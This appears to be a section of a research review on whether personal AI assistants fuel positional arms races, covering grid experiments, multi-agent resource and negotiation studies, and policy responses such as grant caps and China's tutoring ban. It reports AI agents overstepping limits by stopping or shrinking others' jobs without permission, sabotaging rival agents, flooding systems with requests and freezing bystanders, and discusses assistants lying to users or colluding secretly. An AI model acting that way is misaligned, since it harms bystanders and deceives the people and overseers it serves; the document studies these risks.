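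The studies of pay and tax records give moderate support to the idea that getting ahead takes some well-being from other people. They are the strongest evidence here because only the comparison changed, while colleagues and neighbors became no richer or poorer. In the Norwegian study, at least about a fifth of the benefit comes at other people's expense. The share could be much larger, and Luttmer's estimate would put it near 100%, but the richer ZIP codes, the Dutch lottery, and Stevenson and Wolfers's comparisons of countries all count against a share that high. If the true share is near the Norwegian minimum, most of the benefit remains when everyone gains, and people who escape hunger or cold probably keep nearly all of it.

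Users would have trouble noticing the part of their gain in happiness that disappears when everyone else gains too. Someone whose assistant got them a better-paid, higher-status job would probably be more satisfied for years, and would say so if the assistant's maker asked. The colleague who didn't get the job uses a different assistant and would most likely blame the employer.

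## What happens when many people's AI agents compete for the same things?

The colleague who missed out on that job is a bystander, a person affected by an assistant that works for somebody else. Since 2025, researchers have measured how one person's assistant affects bystanders, and what happens when everyone who shares a limited resource has their own agent. Each experiment so far includes only some parts of a positional arms race.

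### When does helping one person disempower another?

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings. One has learned to help its user and the other acts at random. Add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, counting later steps slightly less, and call the total J. The bystander's loss is:

D = J(with the random assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

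If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, even if the bystander still reaches every place. For example, if an assistant opens and shuts a door to suit its user, the bystander may pass through as often as before, but their own actions no longer determine when.

An assistant can harm other people without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan their work.

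Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. In words:

1. Suppose every trade-off action costs the bystander at least δ bits.
2. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions at least η more times per episode than the random one.
3. The bystander then loses at least η × δ bits through them.
4. If everything else the assistant does gives back less than that, the bystander ends up with less empowerment.

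For example, suppose the assistant takes four extra trade-off actions, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by half a bit, for a total of 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions give the bystander back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit overall.

This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which already make the losses larger than the gains. It is mainly useful for showing where the harm comes from. Opportunities to block people do no harm unless the assistant takes them, so the same room can be safe with one assistant and unsafe with another.

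### What happened in the grids?

Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated 5×5 grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward their own goal. Whoever reaches their goal scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. Boxes and walls block the way, and the layouts start with boxes next to the user, so the assistant has something to do.

Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead. Others learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 layouts per row.

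| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but are far too large to be chance in the last two.

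The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to go there.

The power to freeze the bystander had very different effects under the two objectives. When the assistant is trying to get the user to a particular place, a wandering bystander gets in the way, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned to freeze the bystander to prevent this. The empowerment estimate measures how much the user's first move reveals about where the user ends up after three steps, with everyone moving at random after that first move. Because the estimate already assumes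 a randomly moving bystander, the assistant has little to gain by freezing the real one.

That is a plausible account of the rise from 58% to 96%. The fall from 31% to 27% is within sampling error and may not need explaining. The assistant's restraint seems to come from a crude estimate, so we shouldn't conclude from it that empowerment maximizers leave other people alone. Other people's unpredictable moves reduce a person's control, so an assistant with a better model of the bystander might well find freezing worthwhile.

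The percentages count any loss to the bystander, however small. If an assistant's effect on the bystander were pure noise, it would still show a loss in about half the layouts, so 43% and 56% are weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96% is hard to explain as noise. An assistant that picks actions at random is also an odd substitute for no assistance, since it pushes boxes around too. It would presumably also freeze the bystander now and then, which would make the trained assistant look better by comparison.

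Other limits matter more to the argument about arms races than the size of the grid does. There is only one assistant, so there can be no equilibrium among assistants. The bystander has no assistant and never responds to being blocked. The user and the bystander also score points independently of each other, so they aren't competing for a prize.

The experiment supports one step in the argument, that an assistant can widen its user's options at somebody else's expense without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that empowerment is especially harmful, because the usual alternative, inferring what the user wants, did at least as much damage in every row.

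### Do separate agents race each other?

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited thing, such as computing time, clinic appointments or a place in a shared booking. In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents that each served one person.

The computing scenarios come closest to a contest. In each one, 4 to 16 researchers each have a list of jobs to run overnight on a shared budget that can't cover them all. In one example, four people's jobs would use 288 million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process), but the budget is 100 million. The figures below give the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible.

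| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents did much worse, mainly because they stalled and coordinated poorly rather than because they escalated a fight over the budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, whereas in a race, sixteen competitors would be expected to put in more total effort than four. Agents also used tokens on jobs that never finished.

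There were exceptions. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this kind of interference usually produced work of greater total value than episodes of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the interfering agents were setting priorities among the jobs.

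In the clinic scenarios, the Claude agents competed too little. The calendar was full, so an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving someone's routine appointment to another time. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on whatever they heard, and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Firmer instructions would probably not have resolved a real conflict of interest so easily.

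The single agent also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests in one place, so the gap between 64% and 30% reflects both separate interests and scattered information.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes something more like an arms race. Agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Each agent plausibly had to send requests often because the others did. But this is a single run of an experiment that Anthropic describes in a few sentences, and repeating a request uses almost no resources.

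Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals. The newest, Claude Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The software could end up in only one language, much as only one person could leave Cohen's room. The researchers in *Worse Together* had goals that allowed compromise. Perhaps agents escalate when only one can succeed and get by, if imperfectly, when they could share. That would fit both sets of results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. If this is right, competition for top jobs is more worrying than competition for computing budgets, which can be shared.

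### What if all the agents think alike?

Agents built on the same model can also do badly without any race, by all making the same bad choice.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads every day. A trip on a road used by *n* agents took 20 + 80 × *n*/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

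The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch, which might congest the recommended road. Average travel time rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took about 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

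This was not a Nash equilibrium. It was also not a positional arms race, because no agent got ahead of another by staying on the crowded road. The result is relevant to assistants because the contest models assume that competitors take every profitable opportunity, and a population of similar agents may not. Such a population could waste more or less than the models predict.

The result depends heavily on the model. The 50 agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini. With its reasoning mode on, that model shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road, as did Claude Haiku and Gemini agents. Twelve groups of people stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. In that setup, people without an assistant would have done better than people who relied on one.

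The same team found a related problem with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. At the last step of one test, nine jobs remained, and one server had room for six while the other had room for two. Once Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that the bigger server was working, all nine chose it, so six jobs finished when eight could have. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance there, but any agent that switched alone to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed. Giving the agents different numbers, without explaining what the numbers were for, spread out the requests from two other models.

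Assistants that share a model could point all their users toward the same degree or the same employer. That would crowd some careers and leave places empty in others, even if there were enough good jobs for everyone.

### Does it matter how scarce the prize is?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the scarcity of a resource. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use the resource, which had room for between one and six of them. If too many tried, the system overloaded and the agents that had held back scored a point. Otherwise, the agents that had tried scored.

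Johnson compared simple populations with more sophisticated ones, whose agents used different language models, learned from results and sometimes formed groups. The sophisticated populations overloaded the system more often than the simplest one when it had room for fewer than about half the agents. When it had more room, they did better and almost never overloaded it. The threshold stayed near one half for populations of 11 and 15 agents.

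This fits the earlier calculation for Cohen's room, where people kept more control when more of them could leave through the door. The top jobs in a profession are scarce in this sense, but ordinary jobs in a strong economy mostly are not.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The language models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they only predicted the next number in a list of past attendance. The simplest population also had a large advantage, because Johnson set each agent's chance of trying equal to the share of agents the system had room for. With seven agents and room for one, independent tries at that rate overload the system only about 26% of the time. Agents that had to discover the right rate would find it much harder to avoid overload.

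Johnson also reports that some agents won 84% of the time when there was room for only one, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Most of those wins must have come from staying out, because an agent could win by getting in only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload. When people compete for a job, staying out doesn't usually count as winning.

According to Johnson, other researchers ran the same game with larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did worse than smaller ones. Newer models may behave differently.

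### Does a stronger agent gain at the other side's expense?

Price negotiations are a good place to look for gains that cancel, because what one side gains the other loses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who had no say once trading began. In two of the market's four versions, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

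For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, a noticeable advantage given a mean price of about $20. If both sides had the stronger model, the two effects would almost cancel, leaving the price about 23 cents higher. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. This could be a real benefit, or some of those deals might otherwise have gone to other people.

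The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. People who can't tell they are losing have less reason to upgrade, which would slow a race but leave them worse off in the meantime.

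Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from three companies. The results for two OpenAI models show the incentive to upgrade. Each cell gives the buyer's share of the gains from trade.

| | GPT-5 mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini buys** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

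The buyer and the seller each get a larger share by upgrading to the stronger model, whichever model the other uses. Once both have upgraded, the buyer's share is 4 points lower than when neither had. Ana and Ben's certificates had the same structure, except that the two ended up exactly level.

But the shares don't measure the total gains being divided. Across all nine models, the strongest group captured 98.9% of the possible gains from trade and the weakest captured 91.0%. Weak models also accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. So upgrading is only partly positional here, like schooling.

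A more capable model doesn't always win, either. Qwen3-Max was among the strongest models in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' best models. The split depended more on how patient an agent was told to be than on which model it used. Liang and Xu varied one side's patience while holding the other's fixed, so they did not test whether an arms race develops when both sides keep adjusting it.

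Other studies disagree about what gives an agent its advantage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that unequal agents lead to unequal deals. But in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew more about what the other side wanted tended to concede it and get little in return. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results varied a lot with who had written the agent's instructions, and suggests that skill at instructing AI could become a new source of inequality. This finding and Anthropic's could both be true if careful instructions help an agent but telling it to be aggressive doesn't.

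There is also evidence that agents can help people they don't work for. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. When players could hand a turn to an AI agent, groups captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than the 54% that people captured alone. About half of the benefit went to players who weren't using the agent, because they received better offers. The group gain was only marginally significant after correction for testing several kinds of assistance. Still, the result suggests that people can gain from someone else's assistant when there are trades that suit both of them, though people competing for a fixed number of jobs have fewer such trades.

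### Which experiment is missing?

The table shows which parts of the scenario each of the main experiments contains.

| Experiment | One agent per person? | Maximizes a person's empowerment? | Do the others adapt? | Does one person's gain cost another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, grids | No, only the user has one | Yes | No | Sometimes, through blocked paths |
| Paliskara and colleagues, shared resources | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
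| Ezaki and colleagues, roads | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, through congestion |
| Johnson, limited capacity | No people, only devices | No | Yes, in some versions | Partly |
| Anthropic, marketplace | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on price |

The simulations by Shah and colleagues include many empowerment maximizers in equilibrium, but those agents work for themselves and don't compete for a fixed prize. No published study appears to have examined assistants that each maximize their own user's empowerment while competing for a fixed prize. A review by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, found 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but affected other people. The review excluded experiments in which only AI agents interact, so it can't confirm that no such study exists.

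The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Ten simulated applicants would each have a weekly budget of effort to divide among three uses: polishing applications, which only affects their rank; training, which improves both their rank and their work; and learning something unrelated to the competition, such as how to repair a house. Each applicant's assistant would choose the split. The researchers would then vary four things:

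- **The objective.** Some assistants would maximize empowerment and others would infer the applicant's goals, with a group that had no assistants for comparison.
- **The number of people with assistants**, from one to all ten.
- **The number of good jobs**, from one to nine.
- **What each assistant assumes about the others.** It could treat their behavior as fixed or try to predict it.

The assistants would also need to keep learning against one another until none could do better by changing only its own behavior. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the options each user appears to have when considered alone, while the argument is about the options users actually end up with.

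If the worry is right, the first applicant to get an assistant should gain a lot, and most of that gain should disappear by the time all ten have one, while effort on applications stays high. The effect should be strongest when there is only one job and weak when there are nine. The worry would look exaggerated if the assistants moved most of the effort into house repair, or if assistants that inferred their users' goals competed just as hard. In the second case, the race would still occur, but changing the objective from empowerment to inferred goals would not prevent it.

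A simulation could test the claims about options and effort but not the one about well-being, because simulated applicants don't get bored or tired. To test the well-being claim, researchers would need paid volunteers competing for a few prizes worth winning, and assistants that can assign their users another hour of dull work whenever it slightly improves their chances.

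## Could different objectives or rules prevent the race?

Ana's assistant recommends the extra certificate partly because its objective doesn't include Ben. Researchers have proposed objectives that include other people, but one person switching to such an assistant wouldn't end the race. Rules that bind every competitor avoid that problem. Some already exist, because races like this occurred in research funding, job markets and school systems before anyone proposed these assistants.

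### What if the assistant also counts the bystander's options?

The simplest change is to have the assistant maximize the sum of its user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 new grid layouts, where a person had to pick up a key before scoring at a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximized the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest.

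The 52% is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues seem to test the layouts where empowerment rose separately from the others, and a group chosen for its gains will usually pass such a test. Their result across all 106 layouts is firmer. The bystander scored significantly more and the user significantly less, so the bystander's gain came with a real loss for the user, although the two were not competing for a prize.

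In Cohen's room, telling assistants to maximize the sum of everyone's empowerment would hardly restrain anyone. When only one prisoner has an assistant that doubles their weight in the scramble, that prisoner gains slightly more empowerment than the other nine lose together. The total rises by about 0.0015 bits, so an assistant maximizing the total would still coach its user to move faster.

Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but that paper uses a different measure. It treats the group as a single agent and calculates the most information that everyone's combined actions can carry about the next situation. Van der Heiden and colleagues added this measure to the reward of agents that were already working toward a shared goal.

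Coaching one prisoner gains nothing by this measure, because the ten can bring about only eleven outcomes, or 3.46 bits, however fast anyone moves. That removes the reason to race, but the measure also doesn't depend on who has control. If one prisoner held the key and decided who left, the group would still have 3.46 bits.

### How can one number weigh many people's power?

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that does account for who has the power. An earlier version appears in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The 2026 version works as follows:

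1. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates the chance that the person would attain it, given how that person and everyone else are likely to behave. Delay lowers the figure.
2. It squares these chances and adds them up over all possible goals. The base-2 logarithm of the total is the person's power, *I*, in bits. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With only an even chance at each, they have log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.
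3. It combines everyone's power into one number, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ sets how much the people with least power count.
4. It combines P across future times and uncertain outcomes into a long-term score, and favors actions that raise the score.

(Squaring is the setting that Heitzig and Potham suggest. Other exponents above 1 are possible.)

In this table ξ is 1, and Ana and Ben always have 4 bits between them.

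| Ana's bits | Ben's bits | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.09 |

If Ben falls from 2 bits to 1, no gain to Ana can bring P back above 1.00. The protection is strongest for a person's last bit. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, gains to *k* others who have 1 bit each can't make up for the loss as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this holds for only one other person. For the loss to outweigh any gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

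When the system divides something like money between two people, P is usually highest when the shares are equal. The exception is a resource that does little good in small amounts. Suppose 10 units of money buy a course that gives a person 3 bits of power, and 5 units buy nothing. Two equal shares leave both people with 0 bits, and P is −1. If one person gets all 10 units, P rises to −0.17.

Chances at a single job can work the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain four everyday goals for certain and also have an even chance at the job. Each then has log₂ 4.25 = 2.09 bits, and P is 1.09. If Ana is certain to get the job, she has 2.32 bits, Ben has 2, and P rises to 1.15. Maximizing the aggregate would therefore mean assigning the job to one of them in advance, unless ξ is about 10 or more. That would end the race, much as favoring one competitor does in a Tullock contest, but Ben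 could reasonably object.

### Would the aggregate stop the race?

It might encourage one. Suppose Ana and Ben could each take a course that fills every evening for a year. If both take it, each still has an even chance at the job. The course also teaches them a little, which gives each a one-in-five chance of attaining some further goal, such as repairing an old radio. Squaring that chance adds 0.04 to the total:

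- If neither takes the course, each has log₂ 4.25 = 2.087 bits, and P is 1.087.
- If both take it, each has log₂ 4.29 = 2.101 bits, and P is 1.101.

P rises by 0.014 bits, so maximizing this aggregate means giving up two years' worth of evenings for a small chance of a working radio. For people with equal power, P rises whenever each person's power does, however small the gain. Giving extra weight to the people with the least power doesn't help here, because nobody falls behind.

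The result changes if the list of possible goals includes getting the job while keeping one's evenings free. If neither Ana nor Ben takes the course, each has an even chance of achieving this goal too, so P is 1.17. If both take it, neither can achieve the goal, and P falls to 1.10. Heitzig and Potham let a goal be any set of situations, so a designer could include this one. But they require only that every situation belong to at least one goal, which doesn't guarantee that the list covers every burden people mind.

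Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power, which is the central question for a positional arms race. They call for game theory and experiments on it. Their 2025 version gives each person fixed beliefs about what others will do, so the system doesn't have to work out an equilibrium. Those beliefs could easily be wrong once everybody has a new assistant. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, they mention that one could also measure what groups can attain together. Such a measure would at least reflect the fact that Cohen's prisoners can't all leave.

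The system might also stop a race by lying. Heitzig and Potham warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would leave everyone with less power. For example, it could tell Ana and Ben that the employer ignores certificates. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system when people's beliefs about others differ from the system's own predictions.

### Would anyone want such an assistant?

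If Ana's assistant holds back and Ben's doesn't, Ben gets the job. A company whose assistants hold back could therefore lose customers to one that advertises how many of its users got interviews. This pressure may be weaker than it sounds, since the people in Anthropic's marketplace didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. But a difference in who gets hired is easier to advertise than a difference of a couple of dollars in the price of a secondhand item.

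The deeper problem is that the assistant would be less loyal to its user. With ξ at 1, the aggregate gives 256 times as much weight to a small gain for a stranger with 2 bits as to the same gain for a user with 10 bits. A well-off user would be paying for an assistant that worked mostly for other people. If a user told it about a weak spot in their application, it might use this to help a rival.

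Yang and colleagues' equal weighting has a milder version of the same problem. The user gets half the weight with one bystander, but one hundredth with 99. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic. They leave open whose interests an assistant should serve.

An assistant could stay loyal to its user within limits, just as a lawyer argues only for the client but has to follow the court's rules. Heitzig and Potham mention using long-term human power as such a limit instead of a goal, though they caution that sometimes no action might satisfy it. The limit would also have to be fairly loose. If it forbade any loss of power to bystanders, Ana's assistant couldn't even fix the spelling in her cover letter, because that might keep Ben from getting the job.

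Narrower limits, such as a ban on deceiving or obstructing rivals, seem more workable. But they would not affect the certificate race, because neither Ana nor Ben does anything wrong by studying.

### What can rules change?

Rules can apply to the competition instead of the assistant. The table uses the earlier example of ten people competing for a prize of 100,000, where each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort and an hour costs 100.

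| Rule | Effort used up, in total | Total if assistants halve the cost of effort | Each person nets, without assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| At most 40 hours each | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 100% tax on effort, refunded equally | 45,000 | 45,000 | 5,500 |
| Lottery among these ten, entry costs 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Lottery open to anyone, entry costs 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

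When the same effort takes fewer resources, people use fewer resources overall only under the cap and the closed lottery. The figures assume that everyone obeys the rule and that a person's effort doesn't benefit anyone else.

### Caps on applications

The US National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. According to NIH (2025), AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. The agency also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, and it bars reviewers from using AI to write critiques.

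A cap on entries per person limits the total number. Suppose 1,000 researchers compete for 200 grants. If each sends two applications, one application in ten succeeds, and if each sends 40, one in 200 does. Either way the average researcher wins 0.2 grants, but reviewers have to read 40,000 applications instead of 2,000. With a cap of six per researcher, they would never have to read more than 6,000.

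The cap affects few people for now. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024. The rule mostly guards against a future surge in applications. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* shows that it is still in force for the 2026 round. Freelancer.com's monthly limit may have had a similar effect.

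Applicants can shift their effort from the number of applications to the quality of each one. At UC Davis, about two dozen researchers submitted more than six applications in the 2025 fiscal year. The university now advises its researchers to make every proposal as strong as possible, because each one is more valuable. This helps science if the researchers plan better studies, but not if their AI assistants spend weeks rewording the same plan.

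The cap hurts researchers who have more than six good ideas. They could partly avoid this by letting a colleague lead a project, since the cap applies only to lead researchers.

### Signals and lotteries

The American Economic Association lets each new economist on the job market tell up to two employers that they are especially interested. Unlike a tailored letter, this message still shows interest when everyone has an AI assistant, because sending it to one employer leaves fewer to send to others.

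Letting each applicant signal interest to only two employers restores some of the information that AI-written letters destroy, and it takes almost no effort. But the signals show interest, not ability, and they require a central organization that the whole market uses. Employers may also take the lack of a signal as a lack of interest, which hurts applicants with more than two favorites. Assistants that share a model might send everyone's signals to the same two employers.

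A lottery among qualified applicants makes further effort pointless once a person qualifies. How much effort this saves depends on who can enter. If the prize is worth 100,000 and anyone can qualify for 1,000, people keep entering until there are 100 of them, because at that point the expected winnings equal the cost of entry. Together, the entrants still spend as much as the prize is worth. If assistants lower the cost of entry to 500, 200 people enter and the total stays the same. To prevent this waste, the lottery needs either a limit on entrants or a qualification worth having for its own sake.

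The employer also gives up the chance to pick the best applicant. With ten qualified people, the lottery in the table saves 80,000 in effort, so it makes sense unless competition would find someone worth at least 80,000 more than the average qualified applicant. That is plausible for a surgeon or a chief executive, but much less so for one of a hundred similar trainees.

### Taxes on positional spending

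A tax makes competing more expensive. If spending on the contest is taxed at 100%, people put in half as many hours. Their total spending, including the tax, is still 90,000, but half of it is now revenue the government can return. In the earlier example, households put 50 of their 100 units into housing when 33 would be best for everyone. A 100% tax on housing, refunded equally, brings them to 33.

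That rate is right only because exactly half the value of housing in the example was positional. For schooling, the evidence is compatible with a positional share anywhere from 10% to 50%, so a government could easily set the tax far too high. Too high a tax would discourage useful learning, as the tax in the Korean model did. Governments can tax tuition fees and houses, but they can hardly tax studying at home.

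### Could assistants agree on a truce?

Assistants might not need a government to limit the race if they could agree among themselves to stop at, say, one certificate each. In Anthropic's test of rival software agents, the newest model nearly always reached a truce. But an agreement that helps everyone in the competition may hurt people outside it.

In the earlier example, where each hour of work also gave outsiders benefits worth 60, a truce would save the competitors 90,000 and outsiders would lose 54,000, a net gain for society. Once assistants halve the cost of an hour, a truce still saves the competitors 90,000, but outsiders lose 108,000. An agreement that benefited society before assistants made work cheaper could harm it afterward.

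An agreement among sellers not to undercut one another is price fixing under the law, but it is not always obvious which agreements count. In 1991 the US Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and MIT, alleging that they had conspired to limit price competition by agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The universities said the agreement prevented a bidding war for top students and left more money for poor ones.

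If one company's assistants served most applicants for a job, the assistants could coordinate secretly. A public rule such as the cap on grant applications seems safer, because outsiders can see it and object.

### Restricting tutoring in China

In July 2021, the Chinese government began the largest attempt to stop an educational arms race by law, restricting homework and private tutoring for grades 1 to 9. Children in the first two grades were to have no written homework, and older children at most 60 or 90 minutes a day, depending on their grade. Tutoring companies could no longer make a profit from teaching academic subjects, teach them on weekends or holidays, or advertise. The rules mostly exempted art, music and sports, and placed few restrictions on tutoring for senior high school students.

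The number of registered tutoring institutions fell by more than 90% within a year. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that over three million job openings disappeared in four months, and that the government lost at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax within 18 months. Arts and sports training suffered too, although the policy did not target it.

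Studies disagree about whether families stopped racing. Ding, Lei and colleagues, in *When the Load Lightens*, compared junior high school students with senior high school students, whom the policy did not cover, in national surveys up to 2022. They found that:

- Tutoring time fell by almost an hour a week, or about two thirds of the average.
- Family spending on tutoring fell by about 40%.
- Depressive symptoms fell by 0.079 standard deviations, and the share of students with at least mild depression fell by 2.2 percentage points.

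Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, found nearly the opposite. They surveyed about 10,000 mothers online in late 2023, asked them about each year since 2019, and compared cities with stricter and looser enforcement. Stricter enforcement was associated with more tutoring and higher spending, mainly because families hired individual tutors, whom officials find harder to monitor. Parents also spent more time helping with schoolwork.

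Only families above the poorest quarter bought more tutoring. Children in the poorest quarter did worse at school, even though their parents spent much more time helping them. The survey measured school performance by class rank, so other children had presumably moved past them. The unchanged average result means little for the same reason.

Both studies could be right about different periods. Ding and colleagues cover only the first year, when the pandemic still limited in-person contact and families had not had long to find alternatives. In July 2023, parents in Shanghai and Shenzhen told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they were paying for expensive underground tutors, especially since the start of the first summer holiday after Covid restrictions ended.

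The studies also use different methods, each with a weakness. Mothers may misremember what they spent four years earlier. Officials may also enforce the rules hardest where tutoring is already growing, which would make enforcement look like the cause of the growth. Ding and colleagues have to assume that older students would otherwise have followed the same trend as younger ones through the pandemic.

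The policy restricted one way of competing but didn't change what families were competing for. China's elite universities enroll only about 3.4% of applicants, according to a figure cited by Ding and colleagues, so families still had good reason to look for another way to get ahead. An AI tutor at home would be even harder to police than a private teacher.

### Does holding people back help those with least?

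Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue on moral grounds for limiting competition for positional goods, without appealing to envy or to the value of equality for its own sake. In their example, preventing some people from getting doctorates doesn't improve the education of people with master's degrees, but it makes their degrees worth more in the job market. If helping the people with least matters most, this is a reason to hold back those with more, which philosophers call leveling down.

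Freiman replies that leveling down can fail to help the worst off, or even harm them, by the standard used to justify it. Suppose a limit on education opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents six new ones from being created. Those people then have fewer opportunities than they would have had without the limit, even though they rank higher.

Freiman illustrates the possible loss with an estimate that each additional year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's annual growth. If growth fell from 3% to 2.42%, a worker who started on $20,000 a year would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career, or about 16% of lifetime earnings. The loss would be this large only if schooling caused all of that growth, and the estimate may be too high because countries that grow quickly can also afford more schools.

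Freiman also expects that if everyone had the same degree, employers would still have to choose, so applicants would try to stand out through chess, theater or athletics instead, which probably do less for the economy than education. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman adds that when rich parents spend more on their children's schooling, some of the benefit reaches poorer children, and that a cap on such spending would lose that benefit.

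Liu and colleagues' results support the prediction that competition moves elsewhere, and the poorest children seem to have been worse off as a result. But Ding and colleagues found that in the first year, symptoms of depression fell by 0.124 standard deviations among students from families with below-median incomes, compared with 0.054 among the rest. An account of leveling down that counts only jobs and grades would leave out this larger gain in mental health among poorer students.

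Freiman accepts that the question is largely empirical, and the answer probably differs between kinds of effort. The argument from growth is fairly strong against limits on schooling, because schooling teaches people something. It has almost no force against a cap on grant applications or a limit on signals to employers, because other people's jobs don't depend on a rival submitting extra applications.
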